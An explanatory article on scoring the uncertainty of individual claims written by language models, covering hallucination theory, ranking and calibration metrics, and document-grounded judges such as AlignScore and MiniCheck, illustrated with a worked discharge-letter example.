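# Uncertainty scores for language-model claims in high-stakes use: checking against a document or reading the model itself

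## What does an uncertainty score for a generated claim measure?

An uncertainty score estimates how likely a piece of text written by a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is to be wrong. These models answer medical and legal questions fluently, but some of what they write is false. Researchers in the field, which is called uncertainty quantification, try to show doctors and lawyers which parts are probably false, so that they can spend their limited time checking those. Some scores are based on comparing the text with a document, while others use only the model's own behaviour, such as the probabilities behind its words.

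### How a model produces text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The program splits the prompt into tokens and converts each into a list of numbers. Many layers of computation transform these lists, and the last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

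Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole answer. For a prompt x and an answer s with tokens s₁, s₂ and so on, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, write it as

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

Suppose that after "apixaban", a blood-thinning drug, a model gives "5" a probability of 0.90, then "mg" 0.98, "twice" 0.95 and "daily" 0.99. Multiplying these gives about 0.83, which is the probability of this wording, not of the fact. The model might have put some of the remaining probability on "5 mg two times a day", which means the same thing. Semantic entropy, one of the intrinsic scores, corrects for this by grouping answers with the same meaning.

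### Why fluent text can be wrong

Training adjusts the probabilities until the model predicts human-written text well, but such a model can still produce falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors follow even when every sentence in the training text is true. They relate generation to a yes-or-no test on a set of plausible sentences, half of them valid and half random errors. The test classifies a sentence as valid if the model's probability for it exceeds a fixed cut-off. The model's rate of generating errors is at least twice the test's error rate, minus two correction terms. These terms are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and when the model's probabilities match observed frequencies. Where no pattern separates true sentences from false ones, the test misclassifies many of them, so the model must generate errors.

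Birthdays are the standard example, since nothing about a person predicts the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has had only its first round of training should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Kalai and his co-authors also asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

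The argument has limits. An earlier, narrower version of the proof, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), found no statistical reason for errors about facts that recur in the training text or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. But the details of one patient or one contract seldom recur in training text. The bound also does not apply to every possible system. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes none of the errors it predicts.

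Later rounds of training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make the same case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). The plausible falsehoods that result are called *hallucinations*, and on the page they look no different from the true statements around them.

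### Scoring single claims

An average accuracy figure is little help to someone who has to act on an answer. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) put 76 questions to a small Llama model and split its long answers into 1,782 statements, roughly 23 per answer. If 95% of such a model's statements were true, a typical answer would contain about one false statement. But the 95% applies equally to all 23, so it doesn't help the reader choose which ones to check.

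Each claim therefore needs its own score, where a claim is one checkable statement taken from a model's answer. Fadeeva and colleagues extracted claims by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite each answer as statements that make sense on their own. They then prompted it again to find the words in the answer that each statement came from, which lets a researcher match each claim to the token probabilities from the model that wrote the answer.

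A reference document is the text against which someone checks a claim, for instance a patient record, a contract or a passage fetched from a database. Document-grounded scores come from the relation between claim and reference document. The main one is the support score, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the document backs the claim, which a second model usually computes. Intrinsic scores come only from the answering model's probabilities, internal states or outputs, with no outside evidence. (Some authors also speak of "intrinsic hallucinations", meaning statements that contradict the prompt. The two uses of the word have nothing to do with each other.)

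Many papers report confidence instead of uncertainty. Shorinwa and colleagues treat confidence as roughly the reverse of uncertainty, whereas Liu and colleagues use uncertainty to describe how widely the possible answers to a question vary, and confidence to describe one particular answer. The possible answers may vary widely even when one claim within the reply is secure, so a score for the question cannot replace a score for each claim.

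### Faithful and factual

An invented case shows what the two families of score can and cannot detect. A hospital doctor writes in a discharge letter that the patient has started apixaban 5 mg twice daily, which is correct, and that the patient is allergic to penicillin, which is wrong. A language model receives the letter and generates four claims about the patient's treatment.

| Claim | Faithful (the letter supports it) | Factual (it is true) |
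|---|---|---|
| A: Apixaban 5 mg twice daily was started | Yes | Yes |
| B: Apixaban is an anticoagulant | No | Yes |
| C: The patient is allergic to penicillin | Yes | No |
| D: The patient also takes warfarin | No | No |

A claim is faithful if the reference document entails it, meaning that a reader could conclude from the document that the claim is true. A claim is factual if it is true of the world, whatever the document contains. Fadeeva and colleagues make the same distinction and stress that a claim can have either property without the other, as B and C show.

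A perfect support score would be high for A and C and low for B and D. A pharmacist who checked only the low-scoring claims would catch the warfarin, a second anticoagulant that raises the risk of bleeding when combined with the first. She would also spend time on B, which any pharmacology textbook confirms. But she would miss the false allergy even with a perfect score, because the letter contains it.

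Researchers disagree about whether B is an error. Some datasets label every statement that the supplied text does not support as a hallucination, and Fadeeva and colleagues object that this penalises true statements. Whether B is an error depends on how the output will be used. A summary of the letter should reproduce what the doctor wrote, so it should include C but not B. If someone is about to prescribe an antibiotic, all that matters is whether the claims are true.

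Testing whether a claim is true can be nearly the same as testing whether a document supports it. *Listen to the Context* (2025), a study of answers to climate questions, tests faithfulness by comparing each claim with the passages the model received, and factuality by comparing it with evidence retrieved from a larger collection. A claim therefore counts as factual if the larger collection supports it, which assumes that the collection holds the relevant knowledge. If the hospital's other records had copied the mistaken allergy, claim C would pass the factuality test too.

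### Noise and missing knowledge

Researchers classify uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, so a better model would not remove it. Shorinwa and colleagues give the example of tomorrow's temperature, which a model could not predict with certainty however much text it was trained on.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. For example, GPT-4o mini gave 6 as the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2, but the correct digit is 5.

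Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, set out the usual way to separate the two in mathematics. It relies on entropy, a measure of spread that is 0 when a single answer has all the probability and 1 bit when two answers share it equally. Imagine several models, all compatible with the same training data, and average their predictions:

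entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of each model's prediction + disagreement between the models

The average entropy of the models' predictions is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the disagreement between the models is the epistemic part. For example, if two models both give "yes" a probability of one half on a yes-or-no question, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model is certain of "yes" and the other of "no", the average probability is still one half and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic, and more data could show which model is right.

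Nobody can carry out this calculation exactly for a large language model, so practical methods approximate it. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider the division too crude for text generation and propose four sources of uncertainty instead: the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the procedure that picks tokens from them. The older pair of terms is still used because it helps people decide whether to clarify an ambiguous question or find a source to fill a gap in knowledge.

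Claim C fits neither heading well. The letter is clear and the model has reproduced it, so the model's probabilities may show neither kind of uncertainty. A false claim that a model repeats consistently or assigns high probability is a confident error, and an intrinsic score has very little signal with which to detect it.

### Do errors rise to the top?

The most basic requirement for an uncertainty score is that it be higher for false claims than for true ones. Six made-up example claims are enough to compute the common measures of this by hand.

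| Claim | Uncertainty score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | False |
| 2 | 0.70 | True |
| 3 | 0.60 | False |
| 4 | 0.40 | True |
| 5 | 0.30 | True |
| 6 | 0.10 | True |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen true one. Here, claims 1 and 3 are false and the other four are true, so there are eight pairs of a false claim and a true one. Claim 1 scores above all four true claims, and claim 3 scores above claims 4, 5 and 6 but below claim 2. Seven of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

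The precision-recall area is closer to a reviewer's experience. It summarizes precision, the share of claims checked so far that are errors, as a reviewer works down the list from the most suspicious claim. Here the first claim is an error, so precision is 1 out of 1. The next error is the third claim, where precision is 2 out of 3. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each error, which gives 0.83 in this case.

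The prediction rejection ratio measures how much the remaining text improves as someone discards the most uncertain claims. With all six claims, accuracy is 67%. Discarding claim 1 raises it to 80%; discarding claim 2 as well lowers it to 75%, because claim 2 was true; after claim 3 goes, everything left is true. Kang and colleagues give the formula

PRR = (area for the score − area for random discarding) / (area for a perfect score − area for random discarding)

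so that 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Averaging the accuracies from no claims discarded to five, the six claims yield a ratio of 0.83. Fadeeva and colleagues stop discarding at half of the claims, and with that rule the very same ranking yields 0.69. Readers should be slow to compare such ratios across papers.

Kang and colleagues tested fifteen methods on a Llama model's long biographical answers and got AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.70. An AUROC of 0.70 means that in three out of ten pairs of one correct and one incorrect item, the correct item gets the higher uncertainty score. On short trivia questions, AUROCs for the same model ranged from 0.52 to 0.86, depending on the method.

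All these measures depend on labels of which claims are false, and those labels are imperfect. When Fadeeva and colleagues had a GPT-4o model with web search label their claims, its "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" or "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40% of the time. They then reviewed the "false" and "unverifiable" labels by hand, which raised the accuracy of the labels on one model's answers from 78% to 91%. With this much labeling error, a small difference in AUROC between two scores may not reflect a real difference in performance.

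### Can the number be taken at face value?

A score may rank claims correctly and still be useless as a probability. A score is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the claims are right. Kalai and colleagues explain this with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, nine in ten of a language model's claims given a confidence of 0.9 should be true.

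Scores can rank claims well and still be poorly calibrated. If all six scores in the table are divided by ten, their order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.875. But read as probabilities of error, the new scores add up to only 0.3 expected errors, whereas two of the six claims are false. A lawyer who read claim 1's new score of 0.09 as a nine per cent risk of error might well accept the claim, although it is false and has the highest score in the table.

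A score can also be well calibrated without distinguishing true claims from false ones. If exactly one third of the claims are false, a score that gives every claim an error probability of one third is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it rates all the claims the same. An average accuracy figure applied to every claim is a score of this kind.

The gap also appears in real methods. Ou and colleagues tested two intrinsic scores on trivia questions, using the small model Qwen3-4B. The first is the probability of the answer's whole token sequence. The second, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. The table below gives their results. The expected calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and observed accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

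| Score | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.858 | 53.5 percentage points |
| Sequence probability | 0.847 | 21.7 percentage points |

P(True) ranks the answers slightly better, but its calibration error is more than twice as large. A reviewer could use either score to pick out the worst tenth of the answers, but would need to correct both before relying on them to estimate how likely a given answer is to be wrong.

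A model's own statement of confidence deserves particular caution. Shorinwa and colleagues show a chatbot that said it was "100% confident" in a wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica. Training also affects calibration. OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and worse calibration after it.

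Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Isotonic regression uses claims that people have already labelled true or false to fit a step function that converts raw scores into probabilities. Fadeeva and colleagues used it in a method that combines several scores, and the method's results on long answers peaked at around 300 labelled claims. The step function never decreases, so for a single score it can create ties between claims but cannot reverse their order. It therefore cannot correct a score that ranks errors as less uncertain than correct claims.

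### When errors are rare

AUROC does not reflect how common errors are, which matters in medicine and law, where a good system may make few errors but each may do serious harm. Suppose a score, at some cut-off, flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. (Where to put the cut-off depends on how much harm a missed error would do.) Among 1,000 claims with 300 errors, a reviewer receives 240 real errors and 70 false alarms, so 77% of the flags are right. Among 1,000 claims with 20 errors, the same score and cut-off produce 16 real errors and 98 false alarms, so only 14% of the flags are right and the reviewer checks about seven claims for each error found. The AUROC is the same in both cases because the score separates true claims from false ones equally well. The area under the precision-recall curve falls steeply because its value under random guessing equals the share of claims that are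 false.

In Ou and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, sequence probability had an AUROC of about 0.62 on both trivia and school mathematics, but its precision-recall area was 0.37 on trivia and 0.08 on mathematics. They appear to treat correct answers as the positive class, whereas Fadeeva and colleagues use false claims, so the low figure for mathematics reflects how seldom the model solved a problem. Precision-recall area depends on how common the positive class is in either case, so readers need to know which class a paper uses to interpret its figure.

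On long answers from the model Gemma 4B, Fadeeva and colleagues found that the probability of a claim's words had a precision-recall area of 0.061 and a rejection ratio of 0.000, no better than discarding claims at random. Random scoring gives a precision-recall area roughly equal to the share of false claims, which suggests that only about 6% of these claims were false. Although low, the 0.150 that their best method reached on the same answers is therefore a real improvement, but a reviewer relying on it would still check many true claims for each false one.

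## How is a claim scored against a reference document?

A support score comes from several programs run in sequence. One splits the answer into claims, and another rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. A search program then picks passages from the reference document, and a model called a judge estimates whether each passage entails the claim. A fixed rule combines these estimates into one number, which may still need converting into a probability. Any of these steps can go wrong, and the final number doesn't show which one did.

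### Splitting the answer into claims

Claim-by-claim scoring began with FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 and applied to model-written biographies. In *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett count 26 to 41 facts in biographies of 110 to 150 words. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 judgments per biography.

Splitting a sentence into separate facts helps because the document may support only some of them. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model summarised an interview by writing that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. That sentence contains four facts, two about what airlines say and two about what experts dispute. In the interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labor. The document therefore supports three of the four facts, and a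 judge that scores the sentence as a whole may miss that the fourth is unsupported.

The splitter is usually another language model, and it can change the claims. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models*, asked models for biographies of people with invented names such as "Albert Einstan". A splitter might restore the familiar spelling, which would remove the error before the judge received the claim. Their splitting prompt therefore includes a worked example that leaves false details unchanged. A splitter can also drop a condition. If it shortens "stop apixaban if kidney function worsens" to "stop apixaban", the judge scores an instruction that was not in the answer.

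Splitting claims does not reliably make judges more accurate. When Tang and colleagues split each claim into its two to four facts, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points, but their own best model's fell by 1.4. Checking also cost two to four times as much, and they advise against splitting until it brings a clear benefit.

Their claims were mostly single sentences, however, and splitting can help more with longer texts. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a checker sold by their company that sends each part of a claim to several models. It correctly judged 15 news summaries that one of those models had misjudged when given the whole summary at once. AI agents rather than people reviewed the 15 cases, and they attributed eight of the corrections to checking sentence by sentence. Splitting also shows a reviewer which part of a sentence failed, which is useful even if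 accuracy stays the same.

### Making each claim stand alone

Nobody can check the claim "it should be stopped before surgery" without knowing what "it" is. A rewriting step called decontextualization replaces such words with what they refer to. If the letter mentions both apixaban and metformin and the rewriting model picks the wrong drug, the judge scores a claim that the answer did not make.

Tang and colleagues took seven datasets in which sentences depend on context and had GPT-4 rewrite the claims to make sense on their own. GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in each dataset. The rewriting did not improve accuracy for any judge they tested, and it lowered one judge's accuracy by 1.4 points. They suggest that judges can often infer the missing context because the document and the claim are about the same thing. They still consider rewriting necessary when the claim is also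 used as a search query.

Many claims in the standard datasets can't be assessed on their own. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, pooled 14 datasets and had a language model assess each statement without its document. They discarded about 42% of the examples because the statement was ambiguous or impossible to verify by itself. One such statement was "This is not considered overpopulation."

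### Finding the relevant passages

A discharge letter fits into a model's input, but a long patient record or a legal database may not, so a program has to select passages. If the program misses the relevant passage, a claim that the source supports gets a low score. Fadeeva and colleagues used three passages per question from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so a claim about anything more recent would look unsupported even if it were true.

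Length limits have the same effect. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, cut every document off after 1,800 tokens, which removed any evidence past that point. The cutoff hardly mattered for two of the three benchmarks but affected about a quarter of the cases in the third, RAGBench.

Most search programs score each passage separately, which works badly when the evidence is split between two passages and neither looks relevant alone. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) gives a language model all the candidate sentences together so that it can choose a set that is sufficient but not repetitive. In a second version, the model picks one sentence at a time, taking into account those already picked.

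### Judges trained to recognise entailment

Entailment models learn from pairs of texts that people have labelled "entailed", "contradicted" or "neutral". AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues released in 2023, is a widely used example. It is a small model by current standards, with 355 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe how it works. Its developers trained it on 4.7 million text pairs from seven kinds of task, among them entailment, question answering, paraphrase and summarisation. To score a text, the program

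1. cuts the document into chunks of about 350 tokens and the text into sentences;
2. runs the model on every pair of a chunk and a sentence, which gives probabilities for "aligned", "contradicted" and "neutral";
3. keeps the highest "aligned" probability that each sentence gets from any chunk;
4. averages these over the sentences.

In symbols, for n sentences,

AlignScore = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ P(aligned | chunk j, sentence i)

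The average can hide a single error. If three sentences score 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 and a fourth scores 0.05, the average is 0.74, which looks acceptable. This problem doesn't arise for a one-sentence claim, because there is only one score.

AlignScore can fail on names and numbers. Wang and colleagues gave it a text about Napoleon's wife, Marie Louise, and a claim that called her "Mari Louze". The claim scored 0.97, almost as high as the same claim with the correct name. Another text gave the height of a mountain range as "about 2,000 ft". A claim with "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but with "2000 ft" it scored 0.02. A correct drug dose could also score low if the document has "1,000 mg" and the claim has "1000 mg". Wang and colleagues then trained a new model on about a tenth of the data, after cleaning it and adding examples with altered names and numbers. The new model gave "2000 ft" 0.86 and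 "Mari Louze" 0.44, and its average AUROC was higher than AlignScore's on all four groups of datasets they tried.

Tang and colleagues trained their model, MiniCheck, partly on synthetic examples designed so that matching words is not enough to judge a claim. They split a human-written claim into facts and had GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact, so that the fact follows only from both together. GPT-4 then wrote a document that contains all these sentences and so supports the claim. To get a document that does not support the claim, they left out one sentence and had GPT-4 write the document again. About 14,000 synthetic examples, made this way or starting from real documents, and 21,000 existing entailment pairs were enough to train a model with 770 million parameters.

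A newer approach trains a small model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports that such a model, with one billion parameters, scored 78.1% for agreement with human labels on LLM-AggreFact, the main benchmark in this field, where guessing would score 50%. The same model without the reasoning scored 57.5%. Prompting the untrained model to reason made it worse, so the gain came from the training.

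### General language models as judges

A general language model needs no special training for this task. The prompt contains the document, the claim and an instruction to answer yes or no based only on the document. Adding solved examples usually helps. Seo and colleagues put nine in the prompt, and 11 of the 12 general models they tested improved.

The model answers yes or no, and turning that answer into a score requires the probability the model assigned to it. Bouke read this probability directly from a model with 14 billion parameters. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) requested token probabilities from GPT-6 Astra, but the request failed because OpenAI does not release them. With only a yes or no for each claim, a reviewer gets a list of suspicious claims with no indication of which to check first.

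In 2026, several companies began to sell decision models, which return one answer from a fixed list with a probability and write no text. One of these is Jev, and Do Rosario and Atef found a 187-fold difference in cost between it and GPT-6 Astra.

| Judge | What prepares it for the task | Output | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 4.7 million text pairs from seven tasks | Probability of "aligned" | about $0.015 |
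| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | 35,000 text pairs, 14,000 of them artificial | Score from 0 to 1 | about $0.02 |
| Jev | A question with a fixed list of answers | One answer and its probability | $0.048 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Instructions in the prompt | One answer | $8.93 |

The first two costs are based on what Tang and colleagues paid for computing time in 2024, and the other two on list prices in September 2026, so only large differences between the two pairs are meaningful. Astra would cost about 20 cents for the 23 or so claims in a typical long answer. That is little for one legal opinion, but it would add up for a hospital that checks every letter.

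### Combining the passage scores

Tang and colleagues use the same rule as AlignScore. They score the claim against each passage and keep the highest score, because one supporting passage is enough and the other passages are usually about something else.

This rule fails when the evidence is spread across several passages. Suppose one note lists a patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, as 80 on admission, and another lists it as 160 three days later. Neither note alone entails the claim that creatinine doubled, so the highest score is low even though the two notes together support the claim.

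The rule can also produce scores that are too high. If a judge wrongly accepts an unsupported claim on 2% of passages, and its mistakes on different passages are independent, an unsupported claim checked against ten passages has an 18% chance of being accepted. The rule also ignores contradictions. If an old note lists a penicillin allergy and a newer one rules it out, the claim that the patient is allergic gets its highest score from the old note, and the newer one has no effect.

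Giving the judge the whole document avoids some of this, if the model can handle the length. In Bouke's tests on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported parts, MiniCheck had an AUROC of 0.79 on separate passages and 0.83 on the full text. An ordinary entailment model did better on separate passages than on the full text, probably because its training pairs were short.

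### Turning the score into a probability

The usual shortcut is to treat any claim that scores above 0.5 as supported. Tang and colleagues did so and argue that the cut-off matters little, since most judges' scores are close to 0 or 1. Fadeeva and colleagues found many AlignScore values in between and consider them well calibrated. They feed these values directly into a formula that also uses intrinsic scores.

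That does not hold for every judge. Do Rosario and Atef sorted Jev's probabilities into ten groups. In the group where Jev's average probability of support was about 0.05, the document supported 29% of the claims. For 10 of the 495 claims, Jev gave a probability that rounded to 0 or 1 and was wrong. It still ranked the claims well, with an AUROC of 0.87 for separating supported from unsupported claims.

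Isotonic regression can correct such probabilities by fitting a step function to labelled claims. If the labels record whether the document supports each claim, the corrected score is the probability of support. Getting a probability of truth requires labelling the claims as true or false, which is much more work.

### Agreement with human labels

LLM-AggreFact combines eleven datasets of claims, documents and human labels, and has 29,320 claims in its test set. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%, however rare unsupported claims are. The first three rows below are from the public leaderboard on 15 November 2026, as reported by Hobbs and Hinson. The figures for Qwen3-32B are from *HalluGuard* (2025), and the rest are from *ThinknCheck*.

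| Judge | Kind | Average of 11 datasets (%) | RAGTruth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Three models combined | 79.5 | 87.8 |
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 79.5 | 90.5 |
| Jev | Decision model | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| ThinknCheck-1B | Trained to reason | 78.1 | not given |
| Qwen3-32B | General model | 77.6 | 85.9 |
| MiniCheck-7B | Trained on entailment | 77.4 | not given |
| GPT-4o | General model | 75.9 | not given |

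The 95% interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.5 to 80.5, which covers the scores in the first three rows, so their order means little. GauntletScore's developers keep the code and the identity of the three models secret, but they fixed the system before the test, ran it once and published its verdict on every claim.

Scores also vary widely between the datasets that make up the average. The leading systems reach about 90% on REVEAL, which tests steps in a chain of reasoning, but only about 60%, not far above guessing, on ExpertQA, where experts wrote questions in their own fields. A doctor or lawyer would ask questions more like those in ExpertQA, so the lower figure may be the better guide for them.

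A scorer with high balanced accuracy can still raise many false alarms. In the RAGTruth part of the test, only 1,269 of 16,371 claims are unsupported by their documents. GauntletScore catches 91% of these but also rejects 15% of the supported claims. It therefore flags about 1,150 unsupported claims and 2,280 supported ones, so only about one flag in three is correct. Used alone, one of its three component models catches 79% of the unsupported claims and rejects 7% of the supported ones, and nearly half of its flags are correct. Its balanced accuracy is two points lower, but a busy reviewer might prefer it unless a missed error could do serious harm.

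Judges with the same balanced accuracy can also make different mistakes. On 495 claims from the benchmark, Do Rosario and Atef measured 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference well within chance. But Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims and Astra only 14%. Hobbs and Hinson saw the same pattern with other, unnamed models: two decision models accepted about a third of the unsupported claims and a large general model about a fifth, but the general model wrongly rejected more supported ones. For high-stakes use, the share of unsupported claims that a judge accepts is more informative than its balanced accuracy. Using two judges helps less than expected, because Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 claims, three times as many as there would be if their errors were unrelated.

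Balanced accuracy only concerns yes-or-no verdicts. Bouke measured how well judges rank sentences, using AUROC and the best version of each judge.

| Judge | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meeting summaries) | RAGBench (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| Ordinary entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |

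The general model scored highest on every dataset, though only slightly above MiniCheck on RAGTruth, and it needed about 28 times as much computation per sentence as MiniCheck. The RAGBench scores may be low partly because the length limit cut off some of the evidence.

The human labels also contain errors, which makes it hard to tell how much more the judges could improve. Seo and colleagues ran four strong models on 1,749 examples and looked for cases where a model disagreed with the human label and gave a sound argument. They reviewed 344 of these by hand and concluded that 6.7% of all the examples had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the verdict depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for the football club Manchester United. After the corrections, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine judges. But the reviewers only saw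 labels that a model had disputed, so they would have missed any wrong label that all four models agreed with, and the corrections may favour models that reason like those four.

### Silence and contradiction

Suppose a judge gives the four claims about the discharge letter the following support scores.

| Claim | Support score | Faithful | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Apixaban 5 mg twice daily was started | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
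| B: Apixaban is an anticoagulant | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| C: The patient is allergic to penicillin | 0.95 | Yes | No |
| D: The patient also takes warfarin | 0.05 | No | No |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the score wrongly flags the true claim B and passes the false claim C, as even a perfect support score would. To compute an AUROC, each score is subtracted from 1 so that higher numbers mean more uncertainty. If the errors are the unfaithful claims, B and D, all four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 1. If the errors are the false claims, C and D, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. One of those three pairs is C and A, whose scores differ by only 0.02. If the judge had given C 0.98, that pair would be in the wrong order and the AUROC would be 0.5.

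LLM-AggreFact labels claims like B as unsupported, so rejecting them counts as correct. A good result on this benchmark is therefore evidence about faithfulness only.

A low score also doesn't show whether the document contradicts the claim or just doesn't mention it. Suppose the model had added a claim E, that the patient started apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily. The letter gives a different dose, so E might score 0.03, almost the same as D. A judge with three labels could distinguish them, for example with these invented probabilities:

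| Claim | Entailed | Contradicted | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: Apixaban is an anticoagulant | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| D: The patient also takes warfarin | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| E: Apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily was started | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

A reviewer can settle E by rereading the letter, but needs another source, such as a textbook or the pharmacy's records, to check B and D. Three labels still don't show that B is true and D is false, and they don't help with C, which the letter entails.

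A document can contradict a claim by omission. If a letter lists all of a patient's medicines and warfarin is not among them, it contradicts the claim that the patient takes warfarin, but if it lists only the changes made in hospital, the omission is not evidence either way. Few documents state which kind of list they contain, so a judge may have no basis for deciding whether the claim is contradicted or simply not addressed.

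Most current judges don't distinguish claims the document contradicts from claims it neither supports nor contradicts. Tang and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "neutral" into "unsupported" for training, noting that contradictions are rare in their benchmark. AlignScore computes probabilities for "aligned", "contradicted" and "neutral", but its final score uses only the first. The other two would be easy to read out, but they may not be reliable. Many training datasets have only two labels, and when Wang and colleagues converted these to three for their own model, they usually turned "not aligned" into "contradicted". For one dataset that rates how similar two sentences are, they counted every pair rated below 0.3 as a contradiction, although two sentences can be dissimilar without contradicting each other.

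How often the document lacks evidence about a claim depends on where the claim comes from. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o mini explain its verdicts on LLM-AggreFact and sorted the explanations by type. Missing evidence was the reason in less than 1% of cases for one set of news summaries, but in more than 70% for FactCheck-GPT, where a program searches for evidence only after the model has written its answer. When the document comes from a search like this, a low support score will often mean only that the search found no evidence about the claim.

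### Claims that take more than matching

Rao and Callison-Burch found that most verdicts on LLM-AggreFact need only a passage that matches the claim. Checking several steps in sequence was rare, at about 0.9% even in the dataset where it was most common. They kept only the roughly 79% of explanations whose verdict agreed with the human label. The excluded explanations probably covered many of the harder claims, so the benchmark may be somewhat harder than these findings suggest. Even so, a high score on it is weak evidence that a judge can calculate or combine facts.

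In one example, a document gives the boiling point of water as 212F and a claim gives it as 100C. MiniCheck-7B wrongly rejected the claim. A smaller model trained to reason accepted it, although it first wrote in its explanation that 100C equals 100F and then that it equals 212F. A correct verdict can therefore come with faulty reasoning, so a reviewer who relies on the explanation should check it too.

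This smaller model's errors varied by subject. On claims from scientific papers, 41% of its errors came from rejecting a claim because some detail was not spelled out, and 33% came from mishandling negations or dates. On school mathematics, 43% were calculation errors. Larger judges may make different errors, but negations and dates are a particular concern in medical notes, where "no history of stroke" and "history of stroke" differ by one word.

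Small judges generally struggle with claims that combine several facts. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck-7B fell well behind the best general model on two datasets that require several steps of reasoning. When they trained a small model on artificial examples of such claims, it improved on these datasets without getting worse on the others. Longer documents are also harder. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81% for documents under 200 words and between 75% and 78% for those over 400.

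To catch wrong figures, Hobbs and Hinson added a rule to GauntletScore that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the document. The rule caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones.

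## What do a model's probabilities and repeated answers reveal?

Often there is no document to check a claim against, as when a doctor asks a general question about a drug or a search finds nothing relevant. Intrinsic scores still work then. The basic ones use the probabilities of the words in the answer, the model's judgment of its own answer, or the differences between repeated answers to the same question.

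### The probability of the words

The simplest score is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability:

uncertainty = −ln p(s | x)

An answer with a probability of 1 scores 0, and less probable answers score higher. The score penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer only 0.12. A long correct answer can therefore get a higher uncertainty score than a short wrong one.

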